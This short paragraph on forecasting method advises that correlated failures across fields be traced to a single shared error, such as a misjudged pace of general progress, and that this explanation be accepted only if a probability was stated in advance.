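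A forecaster whose predictions fail in several fields at once should first look for a single shared mistake, such as a wrong estimate of general progress. Blaming the pace of general progress afterwards is an easy excuse, so this explanation is legitimate only if the forecaster gave a probability for slow progress in advance and accepts that a good year across many fields may equally be due to one lucky guess.
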